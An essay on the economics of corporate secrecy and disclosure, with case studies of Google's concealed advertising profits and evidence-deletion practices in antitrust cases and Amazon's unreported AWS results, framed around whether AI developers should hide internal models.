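# Corporate secrecy, competitive surprise, and whether AI developers should hide their internal systems

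## What a firm gains and loses by keeping secrets

Corporate secrecy means deliberately withholding information about a business from outsiders, and sometimes from most people inside it. Firms do this for several reasons, some of them disreputable. The reason economists have studied most is competition. A rival that does not know about a new product, or how much it earns, responds late. A competitive surprise is a move that rivals could not prepare for because they did not know of it or its value.

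Courts give trade secrets limited protection. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who steals the information or breaks a promise to keep it, but not a rival who works it out independently. AI developers now face the old question of whether to keep secrets, since they can train a model and use it internally for months before anyone outside hears of it.

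### What a firm can hide, and from whom

A firm can hide that a project exists, how well it performs or how much it earns, how it works, and what the firm plans to do next. It can keep some of these secret while revealing others. Before its share offering in 2004, Google let anyone use its search page but kept its advertising profits private. A soft-drink maker publishes its sales but keeps its recipe secret.

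Rivals use different kinds of information about a project in different ways. If they learn that it exists, they know where to look. If they learn what it earns, they can judge whether it is worth copying. This can matter more than the technical details, because many firms are able to copy a rival's work and lack only a reason to. Knowing the method lowers the cost of copying, and knowing the plan lets a competitor act first.

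Firms may also keep secrets from rivals, investors, customers or authorities, and the motive changes with the audience. After the press discovered Google's secret laboratory for driverless cars and similar projects, De Lia argued in *Hide your research! Not from your competitors but from your investors?* that the company probably feared investors' impatience with long-term spending more than theft. This is one business-school instructor's interpretation of a news story, but the distinction between hiding research from investors and hiding it from competitors is sound. Apple went further and kept projects secret from its own staff. In *Keeping Company Secrets*, Lashinsky (2012) described engineers who had worked on the iPhone's hardware but did not know what its user interface would look like until launch day.

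A firm cannot easily tell its shareholders or customers something without rivals learning it, because rivals read a listed company's disclosures and customers talk. But a regulator can receive a document in confidence, so a firm that hides something from competitors does not necessarily have to hide it from the state. Judging a particular case requires knowing what the firm hid, from whom and for how long, what ended the secrecy, and what rivals or authorities did afterwards.

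### Why rivals make a market hostile

A newcomer with a good product faces established firms that can copy it, undercut it or block it. Copying is usually cheaper than inventing, since the imitator skips the experiments that failed. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked research executives what it would cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). In 67 of 127 lines of business, the median answer for a typical new product without a patent was at most half the innovator's research cost.

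Undercutting takes no technical skill. A large company with other sources of income can sell a rough equivalent below the newcomer's costs, or give it away with something customers already buy, until the newcomer runs out of money. Blocking means closing off what the newcomer needs, for instance by signing exclusive contracts with suppliers and distributors or by patenting neighbouring technology. In a 1994 survey of American industrial laboratories, reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000), 82 percent of the 765 that explained why they patented products said one reason was to stop rivals from patenting related inventions.

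The newcomer's advantage against all this is lead time, the period before rivals match a firm's innovation. It consists of the time rivals take to notice that the innovation is worth matching and the time they then need to match it. Secrecy about profits delays the noticing, while secrecy about methods mostly slows the copying. In the meantime, the firm can build factories, sign up customers and learn to produce more cheaply, so some of its advantage outlasts the secret.

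### Selling the idea, or patenting it

An inventor who fears this kind of competition might prefer to sell the idea to a company better able to defend it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why such sales are difficult. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and then he has no reason to pay. If the seller describes the idea only vaguely to avoid giving it away, buyers will base their offers on what similar ideas have been worth in the past. A completed sale is also risky, because the first buyer can reproduce the information at almost no cost and resell it.

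Arrow concluded that without legal protection, the original owner of information can keep an effective monopoly on it only by using it in-house. He thought this a poor result. Information costs next to nothing to share, so society loses when only one company has it, and that company may not be the one that can make the most of it. The monopoly is also insecure, because any productive use of the information reveals some of it, and employees who change jobs take it with them.

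The legal remedy is a patent, which gives the inventor an exclusive right to the invention for a limited time, generally twenty years from the application, in exchange for publishing it. The inventor can then describe the idea to a buyer without losing it. Secrecy has no expiry date and costs little, but it gives no protection against a competitor who comes up with the same idea. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2012) reviews a large literature on the choice between patents and secrecy. That choice depends largely on whether a customer can see the invention by taking the product apart, whether the owner could detect and prove infringement, and whether a competitor could read the patent and design something just different enough to escape it.

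Executives worry a great deal about what patents disclose. One chemical company executive asked Cohen and colleagues, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" In their survey, 24 percent of respondents named disclosure as the most important reason for not patenting their latest unpatented invention, about the same share as named the ease of inventing around a patent.

### What investors read into silence

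Secrecy also affects how investors value a firm, because they draw conclusions from what it does not tell them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose managers know what their firms are worth and can prove it at no cost. They may stay silent, but they cannot lie. Suppose too that the firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 million dollars. If all the firms stay silent, investors pay the average, 50 million, for any of them. Every firm worth more than 50 million then does better by proving its value. The firms still silent are now worth 25 million on average, so those worth between 25 and 50 million disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. Investors therefore assume that a silent firm has the lowest possible value.

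Firms often keep quiet, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. In a 1983 paper, Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. A firm that publishes useful information suffers a proprietary cost, the loss when rivals use that information. The manager therefore compares the share price after disclosure, less this cost, with the price investors would set if the firm stayed silent. According to Zhu's summary, *Verrecchia (1983)*, the manager releases news above a certain quality and withholds news below it.

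For the evenly spread firms, let c be the proprietary cost of disclosure and t the value below which firms stay silent. Investors price silent firms at their average value, t/2. A firm worth exactly t is indifferent between speaking and silence, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 10 million, firms worth less than 20 million stay silent and investors value them at 10 million. Silence is still a bad sign, but it no longer marks a firm as the very worst. At a cost of 50 million, no firm has a reason to speak.

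*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) restates the general result that a higher fixed cost raises the disclosure threshold. It also restates Verrecchia's later result that the threshold is lower when the manager's information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more. Zhu adds that the proprietary cost may fall as information ages, lowering the threshold, which would help explain why firms often publish later what they would not publish at once.

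The model fits one important case badly, that of a firm that conceals spectacular profits. With a fixed cost of disclosure, the most successful firms disclose and the weaker ones stay silent. To explain the concealment, the cost has to rise with how good the news is. It plausibly does, since a spectacular margin attracts more imitators than a modest one. Suppose that in the same example disclosure would destroy 60 percent of a firm's value. Then even the best firm, worth 100 million, would keep only 40 million if it disclosed, so it would do better to stay silent and accept the average price of 50 million.

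Other conditions weaken the pressure to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that outsiders can infer much less from silence when they cannot tell whether managers have any news. A private company also has no daily share price to defend. It can show its accounts to a few investors who have signed confidentiality agreements and withhold them from everyone else.

### A worked example

Suppose a product earns $10 million a month above normal profit until a rival copies it, and rivals need 12 months to copy it once they notice what it is worth. A firm that publishes its success at launch collects the extra profit for 12 months, a total of $120 million.

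Now suppose the firm hides the product's value, and rivals have a 10 percent chance of discovering it each month. Discovery then takes an average of 1/0.1, or 10, months. Concealment therefore raises the average lead time from 12 months to 22 and adds about 100 million to the extra profit, which rises from 120 million to 220 million.

Outcomes vary widely around the average, with a 27 percent chance that the secret fails within the first three months and an 8 percent chance that it survives for two years. The additional months also come at the end of the product's profitable period, when money is worth less to the firm than it was at the start. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, the 100 million shrinks to about 81 million. Copying time does not affect the comparison, because both totals include the same 12 months. Before discounting, the gain is the monthly profit divided by the monthly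 chance of discovery, so halving that chance to 5 percent doubles the gain to 200 million.

The firm has to weigh this gain against what secrecy costs while it lasts. Partners are slow to build on a product whose success they cannot see, and good engineers would rather join a company that is visibly winning. Capital may also cost more, because investors pay less for a share when they suspect that others know more than they do. Verrecchia's *Essays on Disclosure* proposes reducing information asymmetry, the gap between what insiders and outside investors know, as a starting point for a general theory of why firms disclose. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that secrecy costs the firm 3 million a month in lost partnerships, 1 million in recruiting and 1 million in more expensive financing. Over ten months the total is 50 million, half of what concealment brought in.

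Each month of secrecy earns the firm 10 million and costs it 5 million, so concealment is profitable here whatever the chance of discovery. It would stop being profitable if the monthly costs exceeded the monthly profit. A young firm can easily be in that position, with a product that earns little so far and an urgent need for partners and money.

Announcing can also be more profitable than secrecy because it can keep competitors out. Suppose a rival has not yet made the large investment it needs to compete. If it learns now that another firm already has large capacity and low costs, it may decide that second place is not worth the investment. If it learns this a year later, after spending the money, it will probably stay in. Suppose successful deterrence adds 36 months of extra profit, or 360 million. Publishing at launch is then worth 120 million plus 360 million times the chance that it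 deters the rival, while secrecy is worth 170 million after its costs. Publishing is therefore more profitable if the chance of deterrence is above about 14 percent.

Whether the chance is that high depends largely on what the firm announces. News of a high profit margin encourages rivals to enter the market, while news of a cost advantage, or of a price cut the firm can sustain, discourages them if they believe it. It can therefore make sense for a firm to publicize how far ahead it is while hiding how much money it makes.

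### What firms report about protection and leaks

Two large surveys show how much firms rely on secrecy. Levin and colleagues received answers from 650 research executives in 130 lines of business, who rated each way of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen and colleagues used a more concrete measure and received answers from 1,478 laboratories, which reported the percentage of their innovations that each method had effectively protected over the previous three years. Both surveys separated new products from new processes (ways of making things).

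| Method of protection | Levin and colleagues: products (1–7) | Processes (1–7) | Cohen and colleagues: products (%) | Processes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 | 52.8 | 38.4 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51.0 | 50.6 |
| Patents against copying | 4.33 | 3.52 | 34.8 | 23.3 |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 | 42.7 | 30.7 |

Patents do poorly in both surveys. In the earlier one, drugs were the only heavily sampled industry in which most respondents rated product patents above every other method. Relative to the alternatives, secrecy works better for processes than for products, because some customers will take apart the products they buy, while a firm can keep its processes inside the factory.

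Secrecy also seems to have become more important to firms between the two surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries across both. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting new products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the rise. Differences in the questions may account for part of it, though they give reasons to doubt that this explains all of it. In Japan, where researchers asked firms identical questions at about the same time, respondents rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods, so its appeal depends on more than the technology. In a later American survey by the National Science Foundation and the Census Bureau, on which Jankowski reported, more businesses called trade secrets and trademarks important than any other form of protection.

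These are managers' opinions. Counting innovations can also greatly understate the value of secrecy, for example if secrecy protects only one innovation in ten but that one earns most of the money. Levin and colleagues also excluded firms without publicly traded securities, which left out many start-ups. Start-ups have fewer factories and sales networks to rely on.

Their data allow a check on the example's 12-month copying time. For a typical unpatented product, the median estimate was a year or less in 85 of 129 lines of business. For a major unpatented product, it was one to three years in 89 of them. Twelve months is therefore about right for a typical product and too short for a major one. Some products are hard to copy whatever their owners do. Executives in guided missiles reported very high duplication costs with or without a patent, presumably because missiles are so complicated.

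The 10 percent chance of discovery also has some support. In a 1985 study, Edwin Mansfield gathered data from 100 American firms on how quickly technological information reached their rivals. Rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months on average, and they generally learned its detailed nature and operation within about a year of its development. If leaks come at a steady rate, an average of 12 to 18 months means a monthly chance of roughly 6 to 8 percent, so the example's 10 percent is slightly high. But firms often decide to develop a product well before it earns anything, so much of the time before rivals find out may have passed by launch. Mansfield's figures are also for projects and methods rather than profits, and news of profits may leak faster or slower.

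Rivals can learn what a firm knows in many ways besides theft. Levin's respondents rated independent research as the most effective way to learn about a competitor's new technology, ahead of licensing, for both products and processes. Taking the product apart worked well for products, with a score of 4.83, and hiring the innovator's researchers scored about 4 for each. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) found that engineers in at least one industry regularly gave proprietary know-how to colleagues at competing firms, through informal networks formed through conferences and similar contacts. He thought the habit was probably common elsewhere.

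American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that makes secrets easier to keep, at different times. In *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, Glaeser (2018) used this variation to compare firms before and after their legal protection changed. Firms that came to rely more on trade secrecy disclosed less proprietary information and volunteered more of other kinds, and on balance they became less transparent. How much a company publishes is therefore a poor guide to how open it is about the things that matter.

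Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, studied a doctrine that lets courts stop an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead the employee to use the old employer's secrets. After state courts adopted the doctrine, firms disclosed less about their customers' identities. The effect was stronger in industries threatened by new entrants and among firms that depended less on outside finance. Both patterns fit the theory that firms disclose less when they fear rivals and more when they need investors' money.

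The public's interest in secrecy differs from the firm's. Cohen and colleagues point out that secrecy lets less knowledge spill over to other firms than any other way of protecting an innovation, and such spillovers are an important source of productivity growth. Levin and colleagues doubt that the semiconductor industry, where each advance built on the last, could have progressed as fast as it did in the 1950s and 1960s if individual inventions had been strongly protected.

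All of these studies predate the present AI industry, but the difference between a product and a process still applies. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, can sell access to a model, which lets customers and rivals test it and study its answers. It can also keep the model for its own staff to write software or run experiments, which makes the model more like a manufacturing process that outsiders cannot see. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model in its own work, whether or not the public can use that model. The term covers both a model already on sale that the company's engineers also use and an unreleased model, which is a trained model not available to the public. The company may have announced an unreleased model or kept its existence secret.

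## Google's hidden advertising profits and its concealment from courts

Google did not disclose its advertising profits until the spring of 2004, when a securities rule required it to publish accounts. A few years later, as lawsuits mounted, it began to limit what courts and regulators could find in its employees' messages. Judges in three antitrust cases have condemned this practice, and one of them has ordered Google to give rivals some of its search data.

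### How search ads came to pay

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998 to build a better search engine and gave little thought to how it would earn money. Startup-Book's *Google in the Plex*, a page of extracts from Steven Levy's history *In the Plex*, describes how that changed. An early business plan proposed licensing the search technology to other websites, selling companies a device to search their own files, and advertising. Google expected most of its money to come from licensing, with ads perhaps reaching 10 to 15 percent of revenue. Its first licence, to the software company Red Hat, earned about $20,000. The early ads also disappointed, because hardly anyone clicked on them. In January 2001 Google was handling 70 million searches a day but had yet to make money from them.

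Advertisers paid for those first ads according to how many people saw them, as with magazine ads. In January 2002 Google began testing AdWords Select, in which advertisers bid to appear beside searches for a particular word and paid only when somebody clicked. Google considered both the bid and how often users clicked on each ad, so the highest bid did not always win. Suppose one advertiser bids $1 a click and 1 percent of users click, while another bids 40 cents and 5 percent click. Showing the first ad earns Google 1 cent on average and showing the second earns 2 cents, so the second gets the better position. Users also see ads they are more likely to want.

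Revenue from the auctioned ads soon began to climb. Eric Veach, an engineer who worked on the system, found that some advertisers on the older plan were paying far too little for valuable words. Google then decided to auction everything, which put about $300 million of conventional advertising at risk. Levy gives 2002 as Google's first profitable year, but Battelle Media's *Now That The Other Shoe Has Dropped*, an initial reading of Google's April 2004 share filing, gives 2001.

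### The secret and the rule that ended it

Anyone could see Google's ads, and every advertiser knew what it paid for a click, but outsiders didn't know how many clicks Google sold in total or how much of the money it kept. Brin said in 2002 that the most common feedback on the ads was "What ads?", so even regular users had little sense of the business behind the search page.

Microsoft and Yahoo both had the means to compete. Microsoft had huge cash reserves and supplied the dominant web browser. Yahoo ran one of the most popular sites on the web and was using Google's results to answer its visitors' searches. If either had known early how much a search was worth, it would have had a strong reason to spend heavily on its own search engine and ad system. Page and Brin described this motive for secrecy in general terms in the letter to future shareholders that opened the 2004 filing. They wrote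 that, as a smaller company, Google had kept business information closely held, "and we believe this helped us against competitors". They did not name the competitors, but Battelle Media noted that Microsoft and Yahoo headed the filing's list of risks.

The bankers hired to sell Google's shares had signed up without seeing its accounts. According to Levy, the company invited them to its headquarters on 1 April 2004, where the chief financial officer, George Reyes, showed them slides with respectable profits. The bankers listened politely, though they had heard rumours of better results. Reyes then apologised for showing the wrong slide and replaced it with the real one, which showed more than twice the revenue and profit. He had planned the April Fool's joke with a colleague, Lise Buyer. Because of the rumours, the bankers had evidently not taken Google's silence as a sign of weakness, contrary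 to the simplest disclosure theory.

A legal deadline pushed Google to reveal its profits when it did. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act then required a private company to start reporting much as a listed one does once it had at least 500 holders of a class of shares and more than $10 million in assets. The company had 120 days from the end of the financial year in which it passed both thresholds. Google had given many of its employees shares and options, which helped it recruit but also increased the number of holders and so led to the reporting requirement. Counting from the end of 2003, the deadline fell on 29 April 2004, the day Google filed for its share offering. The founders wrote that this deadline "accelerated our decision" to go public.

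The filing put Google's 2003 revenue at $961.9 million and its profit at $105.6 million, or 11 cents per dollar of revenue. Battelle Media called the finances "quite impressive, though not as impressive as some had claimed". It also noted details that competitors would find useful, such as the share of revenue from ads on other companies' sites and the structure of some partnership deals.

Page and Brin promised investors the information the law required, but said they would "not unnecessarily disclose all of our strengths, strategies and intentions". They also declined to forecast quarterly earnings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a version of the letter on its website titled *Founders' IPO Letter*. That version keeps the refusal to forecast but omits the section on becoming a public company, which contained both remarks about secrecy.

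Google had concealed the success of its new ads for 27 months, counting from the first test of AdWords Select. That is much longer than rivals in Mansfield's survey typically took to learn of a development decision. But the comparison overstates how well Google kept its secret, because the bankers' rumours show that some of the news had already leaked.

### The undisclosed AdSense split

In 2003 Google extended its ads to other companies' websites with a service called AdSense. When a visitor clicked on one of these ads, Google shared the advertiser's payment with the site's publisher. Managers first considered an equal split. According to Levy, Brin feared that a competitor could undercut Google by offering publishers 80 or even 90 percent, so Google gave publishers the larger share. Susan Wojcicki, one of the managers, then proposed keeping the percentage secret from everyone, including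 the publishers, so that no competitor could boast of a better one.

Keeping AdSense's revenue split secret lost Google some goodwill. Gokul Rajaram, who worked on AdSense, told Levy that for the first year he was asked about the split on every panel he joined. People took the silence as proof that Google was stingy, though he thought it was being generous. In May 2010, after about seven years of secrecy, Google announced that publishers received 68 percent of what advertisers paid for ads placed alongside their content, close to what publishers and analysts had long assumed.

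The argument for the policy is better than this outcome suggests. Comparing percentages is misleading if one company's ads sell for more than another's. Suppose Google sells a click for $1 and pays the publisher 68 cents. A rival that sells the same click for 60 cents and passes on 90 percent pays the publisher only 54 cents, yet it can advertise the more generous share. If Google doesn't publish its share, the rival has nothing to compare its 90 percent with, and publishers have to compare the payments they actually receive. But the secrecy also weakened publishers in any negotiation, because they could not tell how much Google was keeping from the sale of their own space.

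### Secrecy or a better product

Google's founders believed that secrecy had helped them, but they were not neutral and offered no evidence. The actions of their rival Yahoo are more informative. In July 2003 Yahoo agreed to buy Overture, the company that had pioneered auctions for search ads, for about $1.6 billion. In February 2004 it replaced Google's results with those of its own search engine. Google had not yet published any profit figures. But Overture was a listed company, and its public accounts showed that search ads made money, so Google's secrecy about its own success could no longer hide that the market was worth entering.

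Microsoft moved more slowly. It had begun work on a search engine by 2003 and launched it in early 2005, about nine months after Google's filing. In February 2008 it offered $44.6 billion for Yahoo, but Yahoo's board rejected the offer. Microsoft might have started sooner or spent more if it had seen Google's accounts in 2002. Secrecy may therefore have gained Google some time against Microsoft, though neither Levy's account nor the founders' letter establishes how much.

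Secrecy may have helped Google build its lead, but it cannot explain why the lead lasted. From 2004 rivals could read Google's results every quarter. If ignorance of its profits had mainly held them back, they should have begun to catch up. Instead, twenty years later, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search.

The timing fits product quality much better. Google was answering 70 million searches a day before it had any profits to hide, so its users must have come for the results. Google still makes this argument in its appeal against Mehta's ruling. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that the company's lawyers wrote that Apple and the browser maker Mozilla chose its search engine "because it gave their users the best experience".

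Mehta put more weight on distribution. Google paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on their devices, and he found that these contracts shut rivals out of the main routes to users. I think the two explanations describe different periods. Good results attracted the first users, advertising to them brought in revenue, and some of that revenue later paid for the default positions. Secrecy about profits could have helped for about two years early on, by sparing Google a bidding war for advertisers and partners while it was still small.

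### Keeping words away from courts

As Google grew, it also had to worry about what lawyers and regulators might read. *How Google Spent 15 Years Creating a Culture of Concealment*, a 2024 *New York Times* article by David Streitfeld reprinted in San Jose Inside, reconstructs the company's response from exhibits and testimony in three antitrust trials. In late 2008, regulators were examining Google's advertising deal with Yahoo, and the company faced several lawsuits over patents, trademarks and copyright. Kent Walker, its top lawyer, and Bill Coughran, an engineering executive, warned employees in a confidential memo that regulators or competitors might seize on careless words, and told them to "think twice" before writing to each other about "hot topics". Google also set its chat tool to delete messages after a day.

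The Justice Department's 1998 lawsuit against Microsoft was a recent warning. It had turned up many damaging memos, including one in which an executive urged colleagues to "continue our jihad". Walker gave a more mundane reason for the change, testifying that Google's employees had been producing 13 times as many emails as those of an average company and that the volume was overwhelming.

Companies may generally delete old messages, but once they expect a lawsuit they must preserve anything relevant to it. They do this through a litigation hold, which tells the employees concerned to keep their records. Google exempted chats from its automatic holds, so employees had to recognise for themselves when a conversation related to a lawsuit and then turn on chat history. The trial evidence suggests that few did, and that some deliberately avoided it. In 2021 an employee asked to keep the history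 of a group chat as a reminder, and a vice president refused because the discussion was getting into "legal and potentially competitive territory". Walker testified that the policy had been "reasonable at the time".

In a 2011 memo, Google also advised its search team to avoid metaphors of war or sport and words such as "market share" and "dominance". Employees marked ordinary business messages as covered by attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice out of court. They copied in a lawyer, who often never replied. In its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google* (2022), the Justice Department accused the company of "extensive and intentional efforts to misuse the attorney-client privilege". One of Google's lawyers had called the practice "fake privilege" in a message that came out at trial. Walker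 denied that there was a culture of concealment and said that some employees took "privileged" to mean "confidential".

The judges were not persuaded. James Donato, who heard the games company Epic's case over Google's app store, described "an ingrained systemic culture of suppression of relevant evidence". He told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and in December 2023 they found for Epic on every count. In the search case, Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail. He imposed no sanctions, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'* reported, but warned that a company that leaves its employees to preserve evidence "does so at its own peril".

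Leonie Brinkema, the judge in the advertising technology case, said at an August 2024 hearing that "an awful lot of evidence has likely been destroyed". In April 2025 she ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the software that sells ad space on websites. Her opinion, excerpted in Tech Policy Press' *Key excerpts judge rules Google monopolized digital advertising tech*, described a "systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules" that "may well be sanctionable". She too imposed no sanctions, because the surviving evidence was enough to find Google liable. According to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025), she added that her decision did not condone the failure to preserve chats. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in September 2026 she set rules for Google's conduct and six years of monitoring, but refused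 to make it sell its ad exchange.

It is hard to say whether the deletions helped Google. Google lost all three cases, at least in large part, which suggests that the deletions did not protect it much, but nobody knows what the lost chats contained. Google argued that the Justice Department had not shown the chats were crucial, and the department replied that it could not show this because Google had deleted them. Two of the three judges declined to impose a penalty, so another company might reasonably conclude that deleting messages is worth the risk.

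The practice lasted about 15 years, until litigation ended it. In 2023 Google began saving chats by default and stopped employees under a litigation hold from turning chat history off. Some employees responded by setting up a WhatsApp group.

### The ranking method and the order to share search data

Google has guarded the details of how it ranks web pages for longer than any of these secrets, although competitors could read about the basic idea from the beginning. Page and Brin described PageRank, which scores a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it, in academic work at Stanford. The university patented the method and licensed it to Google, exclusively until 2011 according to Battelle Media. Google hid most of what it added later, including the weight it gave to other signals and its records of what users clicked on. It has also kept these from website owners, who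 could use them to push poor pages up the results.

On 2 September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some of this information with "qualified competitors", namely data on how users interact with its results and parts of its search index. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* quotes the definition of an index as "a database of publicly available web pages" that a search engine can return. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v Google search case* notes that Google may charge no more than its marginal cost and can withhold its advertising data. Google can also withhold the scores it uses to judge the quality of each page, according to Hougen's *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

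Google must also syndicate its results, which means licensing competitors to show them to their own users. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, explains that a competitor may use these results for at most 40 percent of its queries in the first year, and for fewer later. Sharma hopes competitors will build their own search systems during the order's six years, but warns that the order covers only a small part of what they need. Researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute estimate that Google's index is at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's. The institute fears that Mehta cut the government's proposals so much that the data sharing may achieve little.

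In January 2026 Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing of data and results while it appealed. Its lawyers argued, in a filing quoted in PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to'*, that competitors would gain "vast amounts of Google's proprietary information", which Google could not get back even if it later won. The argument has some force, because competitors would keep what they had learned even if an appeals court cancelled the order. Mehta still denied the request for the time being, since any sharing was months away. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* reports that the government must give Mehta 45 days' notice before sharing begins, and that Google can then ask again.

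The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to hand over any data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) explained that the technical committee overseeing the order had yet to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for who counts as a competitor. In its appeal, Google also asked the court to exclude generative AI companies such as OpenAI, arguing that their products did not exist in the period the case covered. The committee has since told Mehta that such companies can receive syndicated results without being able to use them for "grounding", or basing a chatbot's answers on retrieved material (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026). The federal appeals court in Washington will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta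 Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

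## Amazon's unreported cloud results, 2006 to 2015

Google could keep its advertising profits private until 2004 because it had not yet sold shares to the public. Amazon had been listed since 1997 and published accounts every quarter, yet for nine years outsiders could not tell what its cloud-computing business earned. Amazon's case, unlike Google's, shows that a listed company can sell a product openly and hide only how much money the product makes. Amazon's executives have since said that the business went about seven years without serious competition, but it is doubtful that the hidden results had much to do with that.

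### Computers by the hour

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and data storage over the internet, so companies can pay for only what they use instead of buying servers and running their own data centres. According to GeekWire (2026), the storage service, S3, opened on 14 March 2006 at 15 cents a gigabyte per month. EC2, which rents out computing power, followed in August at 10 cents an hour.

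The first customers were mostly start-ups that could not afford their own data centres. Netflix began moving its streaming service to AWS in 2009, although it competed with Amazon in video. In 2013 AWS won a $600 million contract from the Central Intelligence Agency.

Amazon's managers had considered the risks of openness. In 2002 Colin Bryar, who ran the company's affiliate programme, proposed letting outside programmers use its product catalogue in their own software. A former colleague told GeekWire that nearly all the senior leaders in the room objected, partly because it would educate competitors. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, overruled them. The plan for AWS itself stayed inside the company for longer. *How Andy Jassy helped Amazon own the cloud* (Rao, 2015) describes how Jassy, then an assistant to Bezos, won approval for it in October 2003 and spent two and a half years developing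 it.

### The "Other" line

Amazon reported its North American sales under three headings: media, electronics and general merchandise, and "Other". It included AWS in "Other", alongside advertising and its branded credit cards (CRN, *Amazon To Break Out AWS Financials Starting In 2015*, 2015). "Other" sales were $2.5 billion in 2012, according to NDTV. *We'll soon know more about Amazon's cloud business than ever before* (Fitzpatrick, 2015) put them at $3.7 billion in 2013 and $5.4 billion in 2014. These figures covered only sales, so nobody could tell from them whether AWS made a profit.

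Analysts estimated AWS's sales fairly accurately. Darrow (2015), in *Amazon Web Services is a $5 billion business*, reported that Jillian Mirandi of Technology Business Research thought AWS made up 90 percent of Amazon's "Other" line. That line was $1,204 million in the first quarter of 2014, so her estimate implies about $1,084 million for AWS. Amazon reported a year later that the figure was $1,050 million. A Deutsche Bank analyst's estimate that AWS was selling about $6 billion a year by early 2015 also proved close.

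Outsiders' estimates of profit were much less accurate. The Deutsche Bank analyst thought AWS was unprofitable. Dave Schappell, an early head of product at AWS, told GeekWire that for years he had assumed Amazon was losing billions on it. Outsiders could see falling prices and enormous spending on data centres, both of which suggested losses.

Withholding AWS's results hurt Amazon. Greene (2015), in *Sky-high expectations for release of Amazon Web Services' numbers*, noted that Amazon's shares tumbled in July 2014 after a larger loss than investors expected, which the company blamed partly on expanding AWS and cutting its prices. Shareholders could not weigh these costs against AWS's earnings, which Amazon did not report.

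### The first separate figures

On 29 January 2015 Amazon announced that it would start reporting AWS separately. It first did so on 23 April, with figures for the first three months of the year (Amazon, 2015).

| | First quarter 2014 | First quarter 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS sales | $1,050 million | $1,566 million |
| AWS operating income | $245 million | $265 million |
| AWS operating margin | 23% | 17% |
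| North American operating margin (without AWS) | 3% | 4% |

AWS's sales had risen 49 percent in a year. It brought in only 7 percent of Amazon's sales but 38 percent of the combined operating income of Amazon's three segments. Amazon left the cost of paying employees in shares out of the segment results, which made all three segments look more profitable than they were. The company as a whole lost $57 million in the quarter.

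AWS's profit grew much more slowly than its sales, probably because AWS had cut prices by 28 to 51 percent in a price war the year before. But the business was still far more profitable than outsiders had believed. GeekWire reports that Amazon's shares rose 15 percent on the news. Greene had put the company's market value at $178.8 billion the day before the results, so the rise was worth roughly $27 billion, though some of it may have been a response to other parts of the results. Investors had undervalued the business while Amazon kept its good results unreported, much as disclosure theory predicts.

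Greene attributed the change to federal accounting standards, which require companies to report separately on units as large as AWS had become. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2015), the notice it filed with the securities regulator, instead cited changes in how the company evaluated and managed its business. Both explanations can be true, because the standards define a segment largely by which results top managers regularly review, and require separate figures once a segment reaches a tenth of the company's sales, profits or assets. In early 2014 AWS had only 5 percent of Amazon's sales, but it earned 46 percent of the combined profits of the segments that made money. AWS therefore seems to have been large enough to require separate figures at least a year before Amazon reported them, and the company's say over what counted as a segment probably let it delay.

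By then Amazon may also have wanted to publish its cloud results. Rao reported that analysts including Lydia Leong of the research firm Gartner saw the disclosure as a message to customers and competitors that AWS had the scale and profits to keep its lead.

### The seven-year head start

Jassy, who ran AWS from the beginning, told Rao in 2015 that nobody on his team had imagined they would get such a long head start. Fortune (2020) reported that he said AWS had a lead of six to seven years and that Amazon was surprised how long competitors took to catch on.

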